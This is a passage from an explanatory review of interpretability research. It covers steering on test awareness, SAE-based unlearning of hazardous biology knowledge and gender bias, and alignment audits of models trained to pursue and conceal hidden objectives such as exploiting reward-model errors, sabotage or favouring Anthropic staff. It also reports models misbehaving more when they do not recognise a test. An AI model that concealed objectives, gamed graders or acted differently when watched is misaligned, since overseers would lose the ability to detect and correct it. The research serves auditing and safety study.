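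Steering can also make a model misbehave by damaging it, so the team repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features at the same strength. Steering with these features reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misbehaviour. The team also excluded nonsensical answers. The results with random features make general damage an unlikely explanation, but Anthropic acknowledges that milder damage to the model's reasoning could have contributed in individual cases.

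A stricter version of the random control draws the random features from the same pool as the chosen ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this on three open models while studying emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers started from the 200 features whose activity had shifted most. The features they selected by meaning produced coherent misaligned answers at average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, against 0.06% to 0.20% for 50 random features from the same pool. Reading what the features meant therefore helped to find the ones that produced misaligned answers, which a comparison with random features from the whole dictionary could not have shown.

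Anthropic also checked whether the features are related to the model's behaviour when nobody is steering it. The team collected 1,000 answers to the same scenarios from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, so these features explain only a small part of the model's behaviour.

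The effect of steering varied a lot between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. The often-quoted rise from 0% to about 8% comes from the most effective direction on the most responsive of these three tests.

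Google DeepMind observes that the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Back in 2024, its researchers would have expected SAEs to have an advantage with a concept this abstract. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes from such results that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, but work less well than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

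The comparison between the two kinds of direction was not very strict, because Anthropic scaled all the SAE directions to the same length but multiplied the four prompt-based ones by a constant, which left their lengths different. Stronger steering might therefore explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, an auditing model held longer conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was the "fake or suspicious content" feature. Even if the two methods worked equally well, prompts would be the better choice, because writing a pair of sentences takes almost no effort and an SAE has to be trained.

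The SAE also helped the team decide what to investigate. When they compared an early version of the model with the final one, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most on the misbehaviour tests. The team studied test recognition partly because of this result and partly because the model had begun to mention tests more often, which anyone could see by reading its answers. A language model labelled most of the features in that comparison, but people rewrote the labels of the four the team singled out.

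## Can dictionary features remove knowledge or bias from a model?

Steering adds a concept to a model's output, while removal has to take one out and leave everything else intact. Each removal result therefore consists of two numbers, one for how much of the target remains and one for how much of everything else is preserved. Either number is easy to get right alone, because a model that writes only gibberish can't help anyone build a weapon, and an unmodified model keeps all its abilities.

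SAEs looked well suited to removing knowledge or bias from a model. If a feature represents one concept, suppressing it should remove that concept and little else. Finetuning (further training) instead changes many weights at once in ways that are hard to interpret.

### Suppressing biology features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from WMDP, a public benchmark that stands in for knowledge useful for weapons. The older Gemma 2B model got 44% right, but guessing gives 25%, so many of its correct answers may have been luck. The team therefore kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for this model.

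They measured side effects by the model's accuracy on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, filtered in the same way, and by how much worse it became at predicting ordinary web text.

The baseline was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a standard method that finetunes a few layers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_{\text{forget}} - c\,u\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|x_{\text{retain}} - x^{0}_{\text{retain}}\|_2^2$$

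The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a vector of size $c$ in a random direction $u$. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values $x^0$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The SAE method changes no weights:

1. Count how often each feature is active on hazardous text and on Wikipedia text.
2. Discard features that are active too often on Wikipedia, for example on more than 1% of tokens.
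3. Keep the 10 to 50 remaining features that are most often active on the hazardous text.
4. Whenever one of them is active, replace its activity with a fixed negative number.

Setting a feature to a negative value can have a different effect from setting it to zero. One feature in Gemma 2B responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, with a highest activity of about 11. With the feature set to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with more than 99% confidence. At about −20, it chose a wrong answer with the same confidence, though it still answered correctly in 5 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. The negative setting therefore did more than remove a concept, because it pushed the model in the opposite direction, toward a confident wrong answer.

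Applied to several features at once in Gemma 2 2B, the method lowered the hazardous-biology score about as much as RMU did. Its side effects were worse than RMU's on unrelated questions but milder on web-text prediction. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or how they are used would have to change a lot.

They also ran a control that pushed at the same times but in the direction of a random feature. This removed much less knowledge on Gemma 2 2B, but it worked just as well on the older model. That suggests the chosen features in the older model were useful mainly for detecting when to push, and almost any large push at those times would have worked.

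### Intervening only when the topic comes up

If removal is partly a matter of recognising the topic, better recognition should reduce the side effects. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, built "dynamic guardrails" on this idea. They choose features by their squared activity on hazardous text relative to ordinary text. For a text of $T$ tokens, they then compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active:

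$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{some chosen feature is active at token } t]$$

If this share exceeds the threshold, the method sets every chosen feature to a large negative value at every token in the text. Otherwise, it leaves the text unchanged. Only about 5% of ordinary texts exceed the threshold.

The team compared six baselines on Gemma 2 2B. For each method, they report the setting that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the score on the unrelated questions:

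| Method | Hazardous biology, % correct | Unrelated questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100 | 100 |
| Four other unlearning methods | 95.0 to 99.4 | 99.4 to 99.7 |
| Fixed suppression (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 |

The 20-point gap over RMU is far too large to be chance on a set of 522 hazardous questions. Most of the protection for other knowledge comes from the threshold. Without it, strong suppression still removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered the score on unrelated questions.

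However, none of the six baselines is a linear probe that recognises the topic and then blocks the answer. A method that recognises a topic and then disrupts the model should have to outperform such a probe. Given how well probes detected harmful requests, I wouldn't expect the probe to do much worse, if at all.

The unrelated questions are also far from the target topic. None covers ordinary biology, so a method that blocked the whole subject would pass. The team's cybersecurity version includes biology questions but drops computer science, which again leaves out the subject closest to the target.

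In a stricter test, the team tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about them. The guardrails cut the score on the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU also preserved knowledge of the encyclopedia but left the score on the books at 32.6. The guardrails were less effective against word-for-word recitation, which fell by only 45%.

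### Choosing what to suppress by its label

Muhamed and colleagues also tested the labels. They searched Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features, for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 best matches for each, without using any hazardous or ordinary text to choose them. The guardrails built on these features still beat RMU and fixed suppression. This is good evidence that the labels identify the right subject, but weaker evidence that they identify the dangerous part of it, because the side-effect questions don't cover the neighbouring material and the team chose the threshold after seeing the results for several.

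Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used a label in a stranger way. Whenever one of ten biology features became active, they set a different feature, which GPT-4o had labelled as related to refusal, to −500. They scored the result by how much above-chance accuracy survives:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25}\right), \qquad \text{score} = R_{\text{general}}\,(1 - R_{\text{hazardous}})$$

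RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.6% to 31.5%, so $R_{\text{hazardous}}$ is 0.065/0.336, or 0.19. It removed no general knowledge, so its score is 0.81. The refusal feature left 0.06 of the hazardous knowledge and 0.88 of the general knowledge, for a score of 0.82. The features score 0.01 or 0.02 higher than RMU, but the formula treats the two kinds of loss as interchangeable, so a developer who wants a useful model might well prefer RMU.

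The label doesn't explain the result either. If the feature promotes refusal, a large negative value should make the model refuse less. The team compared this method with RMU and another way of suppressing features, but didn't test a random feature in place of the refusal feature, so the method may have worked simply because the value was large.

### Does the knowledge stay removed?

All of these SAE methods leave the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can switch the suppression off. The methods therefore make sense only for models that people use through a developer's service. *CRISP* (2025) removes this limitation by finetuning the model to suppress the chosen features when it processes text about the target topic.

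Muhamed and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by finetuning on the hazardous questions. RMU's protection disappeared quickly. Guardrails added after the finetuning held up better but weakened with more training. With both RMU and guardrails, accuracy stayed near chance throughout. The test favours the guardrails somewhat, because the attacker can alter RMU's weights but not the guardrails.

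Lamsiyah and colleagues don't rank these methods. They argue that a fair comparison would need the same target knowledge, test questions, retained tasks and relearning attacks. They also propose combining different dictionaries with the same selection rules and thresholds, alongside dense probes and ordinary steering directions. That would show whether the dictionary or the threshold is responsible for any improvement.

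SAEs have done well at removing concepts from image generators. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) scored each SAE feature in Stable Diffusion by its share of all feature activity on images with a concept, minus its share on other images, and suppressed the features with the highest scores. On a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, they report better results than earlier methods, most of which finetune the model. But they trained the SAEs on 81,600 prompts that covered exactly these styles and objects, so the dictionary had many examples to learn them from. Even so, *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that a single concept may be spread over several of SAeUron's features, and proposes training SAEs with concept labels instead.

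### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In unlearning, the baseline starts with a known target and plenty of text about it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the data can't show what to remove. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so the classifier had no basis for learning to use profession rather than gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier was right 61.9% of the time overall and 24.4% of the time in its worst group.

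Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with a large effect. There were 67.
2. Read the texts on which each feature is most active and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data without those features.

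The estimate in step 1 avoids switching off every feature in turn. If $m$ is the classifier's error and $h_i$ is the feature's activity, switching the feature off changes $m$ by roughly

$$\Delta m \approx -h_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

The team used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten levels of activity.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
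| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to a list of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the missing labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with the missing labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

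The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, and 50% is ideal.

SHIFT tests the interpretation of each feature as well as the feature itself, because the training data can't correct a mistake. If the team had mistaken a feature for medical work for a feature for women, switching it off would have hurt the classifier. The team's choices did as well overall as a selection that used the missing labels, and better in the worst group. A random choice of 55 features would be a useful control. It would remove about ten of the twelve features the team kept, so it should do much worse if the interpretations mattered.

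Using dictionary features instead of neurons also mattered. The team gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because almost none of the neurons were readable, and even neurons chosen using the missing labels did much worse than features. But the table doesn't include the alternative that Marks learned of later, deleting gendered words from the biographies. The people who read the features had also set up the experiment, so they knew to look for gender.

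### Replacing the reader with a language model

In the original version of SHIFT, people interpret the features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave this job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude saw the five texts that activated it most strongly and the five tokens it promoted most, then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept. Claude often missed real connections, so the team counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

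They compared its ratings with 60 of their own, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, the two would have agreed on 72% and 79% of features, respectively. That is modest for a judgement as simple as whether a feature relates to gender, and the team had already improved the prompt by studying disagreements.

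To compare SAEs, they measure how much of the possible improvement the removal achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

The three accuracies are for the classifier after removal, the same classifier before removal, and a classifier trained on balanced data. The original SHIFT result gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The team also tried a version without a judge, which picks the features that contribute most to a probe for gender. Its scores had a 0.81 correlation with those from the version with a judge, and Karvonen and colleagues adopted it for SAEBench to avoid the judge's cost and possible biases. This is a sensible way to rank SAEs, but it doesn't test interpretations of the features. The features are selected using a probe trained on gender labels, so a wrong description of a feature can't lower the score.

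### Keeping regular expressions out of code

A company called Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. The model kept using regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) despite instructions not to. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *sieve coding*, trained SAEs for this task on Llama 3.1 8B's activations over a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, which took about nine hours on one high-end graphics processor. They used features for regular expressions to detect when the model was about to write one and to steer it away.

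In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks called this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, if the result holds up. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The researchers also tested probes and steering directions trained on examples they had collected. SAE features did better than these baselines, apparently because good examples were hard to collect and steering with the features had fewer side effects.

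Marks found the second reason surprising, since people can usually state in a prompt exactly what to avoid. Here the instructions were so long that fixing one problem in the prompt caused another, and Marks guessed that larger models would handle them better. Marks also estimated about a 30% chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their probe data, and thought that someone skilled at generating examples could probably beat the SAEs.

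A simpler baseline was missing. Software can easily recognise a regular expression, so the company could discard and regenerate any block of code that contains one. Pai considered a related form of resampling reasonable but expensive, and reported that repeating the instruction just before generation hadn't helped.

### When did features win?

Features did best on concepts that are easy to recognise, such as gender, regular expressions and artistic styles, which all leave clear signs in a text or an image. Dangerous biology is harder to separate from ordinary biology, because the two share most of their vocabulary and facts. The guardrails succeeded on dangerous biology, but their test only required them to distinguish biology from subjects such as history.

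The data available to the baseline mattered at least as much. RMU had large collections of hazardous and ordinary text, and it beat fixed suppression. In SHIFT, the baselines had no examples that separated gender from profession, and the features easily outperformed them. Ordinary training with such examples reached 93.0%, almost exactly what SHIFT achieved with retraining, so the features there replaced missing labels. The regular-expression case lies in between, because examples could be made but were hard to make well.

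Of these methods, only SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted cue in advance. RMU requires text about its target, and a prompt or word filter has to specify what to avoid. A list of features could reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, which would be a much larger advantage than a few points of accuracy. But the researchers knew the target in every experiment here, including those with SHIFT, so none of the experiments measured that advantage.

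## Did interpretability help the first audits find a hidden objective?

An alignment audit tests whether features can reveal something that the investigators weren't already looking for. Scoring an audit requires someone who knows the right answer, because if investigators find nothing wrong with an ordinary chatbot, nobody can tell whether they missed something or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden objective and ask people who know nothing about the training to identify the objective.

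### A model that exploits its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these errors as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

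The model also exploited the other five, and new errors that the researchers described to it during testing. The behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective: to do whatever reward models reward. At first it readily admitted this, so they trained it to keep the objective secret.

Four teams then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, each team learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others with the same cause. Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors.

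### What the features contributed

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and it used SAE features:

1. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. The researcher looked through the features that were active on these sentences.
3. One of them was most active on training texts about errors in reward models.
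4. These texts were the planted documents. Once a team had found them, it could get the full list by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about such errors.

The researchers later found the planted documents just as effectively with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. They searched the training data with the same sentence. This didn't require access to the model's internals, because both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The features therefore fail the usefulness test for this step, although using them had looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

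The features did better when an auditor started from an odd output, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text returns more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes the recipe concern reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers could confirm that the features caused the model to add chocolate, which document search can't show.

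The omelette example shows that features can succeed where one particular query fails, but not that they make an audit more likely to succeed. An auditor whose first query returns recipes can try another, and a query about unintended AI behaviour would have worked. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

### What questioning the model contributed

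Some teams made progress by talking to the model. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the beginning of its answer as private notes about what not to mention, it sometimes went on to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

The researchers also found that the model avoided revealing the reward-model errors mainly when it was writing as the assistant. It revealed something about them in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of the conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. At the higher rate, an auditor who reads 20 samples has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. But the researchers measured these rates after the game, when they knew which answers were revealing.

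The way the researchers planted the objective probably made all of these methods work better. In a comment on the forum version of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one researcher notes that 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt contained information about the errors. The researcher calls this an artefact of the training and thinks the rate would have been near zero if the documents had been in the model's original training data.

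A later replication supports this caution. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model to hide it. They then ran each of these two methods 100 times, and the methods almost never worked. At the original rate, the third-person method would have succeeded about 11 times.

The replication also used a public SAE that was not trained on the planted documents, unlike the SAE in the original game. One feature in the public SAE was active on those documents and when the model exploited several different errors, for example by recommending films or adding unnecessary decimal places. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an ordinary label might have led an auditor to ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues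 did not run an auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

### Four teams cannot isolate the value of the features

According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, three teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model:

| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With access to the model's internals | 3 teams, all successful | No team |
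| Queries only | No team | 1 team, unsuccessful |

The unsuccessful team lacked both kinds of access, so we can't tell from the result which one mattered. Anthropic attributes the failure to the missing data, which is plausible because finding the planted documents was the breakthrough for the other three teams. But if one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance it would be this one. To measure the value of the features, Anthropic would have needed teams with data but no SAE, and teams with an SAE but no data.

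The teams also differed in skill and chose their own methods, so the team that succeeded in 90 minutes may have done so partly because it had a good researcher. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

### Replacing the teams with agents

An AI agent can replay the same game from the same starting state as often as researchers like, whereas people know the answer after the first round. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers had an investigator agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, play the game. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions.

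The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes on the work, adds that the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that each run took three to eight hours.

Pooling helps because ten attempts are likely to include a good one. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

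$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

The outer agent succeeded much less often than that. In many of its failed runs, it probably had the right answer but did not recognise it among the wrong ones, so producing more findings is of limited value without a way to tell which to accept.

The team compared agents with different sets of tools and found that interpretability and semantic search were key to winning. Boyer's summary is that agents needed one or the other. This suggests that the two tools partly substitute for each other. If so, an auditor who already has semantic search would gain less from adding an SAE.

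The SAE's training data also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on text without them. Training on the planted documents is legitimate, because a developer can train an SAE on its own model's data. But the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search that data, which is less useful if a harmful objective doesn't come from identifiable documents.

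The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models. They warn that the agent is an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors, because it struggles in ways people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### The same model in 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 to test natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into paragraphs of text. They trained these and an SAE on generic text without the planted documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original paper and so couldn't recite the answer.

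Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs when they had the new tool and in less than 3% when they didn't. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias.

The SAE did not reliably improve the audits, with or without access to the training data. It had features for individual behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

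This is a success for AI-generated findings, because the agent used AI-written descriptions of activations to reach an answer it could rarely reach without them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' prior knowledge of the model helped to some extent. They trained their tools on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors, and versions trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the 2025 rules undervalued it. That change is reasonable but could favour the new tool. The tool also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

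How much the new tool helped depended on which training data the agent could search. The tool helped when the agent could search all of it. When the agent could search only the first stage of training, which contained the planted documents, search worked well by itself and the tool added nothing. Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the first stage, because they assumed that misalignment starts in later training and mostly searched there.

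### Three models with known secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared more methods on simpler secrets. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. They gave a smaller language model, the auditor, one conversation and the output of one method, and had it guess the secret.

The prompt-based methods again worked by changing the model's role or starting its answer. In one, the researchers began the answer with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. The internal methods gave the auditor either SAE feature descriptions or words that the model's activations pointed to at a middle layer. On prompts that asked for the secret directly, the results were:

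| Secret | Best prompt-based methods | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| A word the model gives hints about but never writes | Little effect | Little effect |
| An encoded instruction the model follows | Over 90% success | Better than the conversation alone, but worse than prompting |
| The user's gender | Over 90% success | Better than the conversation alone, but worse than prompting |

Prompting clearly worked best on two secrets. For the secret word, it worked noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English one.

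These direct questions are hard for internal methods because a model can refuse to answer them without using its secret, which may then be absent from the activations. On ordinary questions, where the secret affects the answer, internal methods raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same information from the model before it had learned the secret. That generally didn't help the auditor, so the gain came from the secret rather than the extra text. But they gave the auditor the prompt-based methods only on the direct questions, so the study doesn't show which approach works better on ordinary ones.

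Lists of words taken straight from the activations helped the auditor more than AI-written descriptions of SAE features. The descriptions were a weakness because they were often broad and varied in quality, while the secrets were specific.

An earlier draft reported much better results for internal methods on the secret word. The researchers had trained that model only on conversations about the word, which left traces of it in the activations even when it was irrelevant. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, and most of the advantage disappeared. If they had tested only the first model, they would have credited the tools with finding the word when the training had made it easy to find.

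### What one planted model can show

Testing a tool on one model with a planted objective can show that the tool can uncover a hidden objective. It can also reveal a missing baseline, as happened with semantic search in the original game. But it can't show how often the tool would help with other models, because the objective, the training method and the amount of unrelated data all affect the result.

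It also can't measure false alarms, because an auditor who suspects every model of hiding something will always be right about a model that does. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both harmless models a quarter of the time.

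Planted behaviours may also differ from the ones that models develop on their own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted and asked agents to predict how changes to the prompt would affect them. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an objective, but the result is a reason not to assume that success with planted objectives will carry over to ones that models develop on their own.

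More runs on the same model can't solve this problem. Suppose a tool's true gain varies between models with a standard deviation of $s$, and that chance adds an error of $\sigma$ to the gain measured from one run with the tool and one without. With $M$ models and $R$ pairs of runs on each, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MR}}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $s = 0.20$ and $\sigma = 0.57$, where this $\sigma$ corresponds to success rates of about 20%. With 200 pairs of runs on one model, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, nearly all of it from the choice of model. Spreading the same 200 pairs over 20 models reduces it to about 6 points. The 2025 agents had made hundreds of runs possible, but auditors also needed many models to run them on, which AuditBench later provided.

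## Which tools help an AI auditor across many models?

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench's 56 models by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four separate versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

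To plant the behaviour, the team trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and the rest on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed it. They also trained every model not to confess to the behaviour, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the other half.

The auditor is an investigator agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most set-ups it has one extra tool. At the end of a run it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each pairing of model and tool gets 16 runs, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs. The scoring is generous because wrong guesses are not penalised. Someone auditing a real model would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

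### Success rates

The three best tools build on methods already tried on the hidden-objective model: having the model continue raw text (text completion), having it write the user's side of a conversation (user sampling), and writing the first words of its answer for it (prefilling). Each tool has a plain version, where the agent writes every prompt itself, and a "scaffolded" version, where a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once.

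| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain versions made no difference, so the gain came from the large supply of varied prompts. Petri helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognised the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit sabotage, so they are a poor match for many of these behaviours.

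Five of the tools use the model's activations. The two strongest were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and a steering direction derived from prefills that tend to produce confessions. Neither SAE features nor the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer's activations would predict, helped much on any type of model.

The test was somewhat unfavourable to the SAE. The agent received a fixed list of features from 50 generic prompts and couldn't look up the features active in its own conversations. With the scaffolded tools, it could give a hint about what to try. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it had no features learned from the planted behaviours.

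When Sheshadri and colleagues first published the benchmark in March 2026, chat alone had a success rate of about 37%. They later found a mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession. In about 11% of the training pairs, the target text was a user's message, so the models had begun to invent users' replies. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Scaffolded prompt-based tools performed best both before and after the correction.

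### Results depend on how researchers planted the behaviour

The average effect of the five activation-based tools changes sign between types of model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

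Each row covers only 14 models, so the small losses in the last two rows might be due to chance. But those rows show no evidence that these tools help on the harder models.

The prompt-based tools also did much better on models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion had success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and all four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

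A likely reason is that text completion prompts a document-trained model to write more documents like the ones it learned from. That is a legitimate way to catch such a model, but it reveals little about a behaviour that no document describes. More generally, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studied models with about a billion parameters, concludes that how well interpretability tools can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method.

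An audit may also fail because the planted behaviour is too weak to find, rather than because of the tool. The team released a second set of models based on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. The main results use the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

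### The regulation case

On the model sceptical of AI regulation, where SAE features had raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, other tools did better still:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

Whether the features pass the usefulness test therefore depends on the baseline. They beat chat alone but do 44 percentage points worse than scaffolded prefilling. An auditor who could use any of the tools would have no reason to pick them. Prefilling is also easier to set up, because it needs neither a trained SAE nor access to activations.

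The agent had only one extra tool at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining features with prefilling would work better than prefilling alone. Prefilling failed in only one run on this model, which left almost no room for improvement. The conversation-trained models would be a better test of the combination, since every tool fails often on them.

The model that praises Anthropic researchers is a useful comparison because the team didn't use that behaviour while developing its tools. Chat alone rarely exposed it, and none of the activation-based tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming to work at different AI companies and saw that the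 model's answers changed.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help the agent

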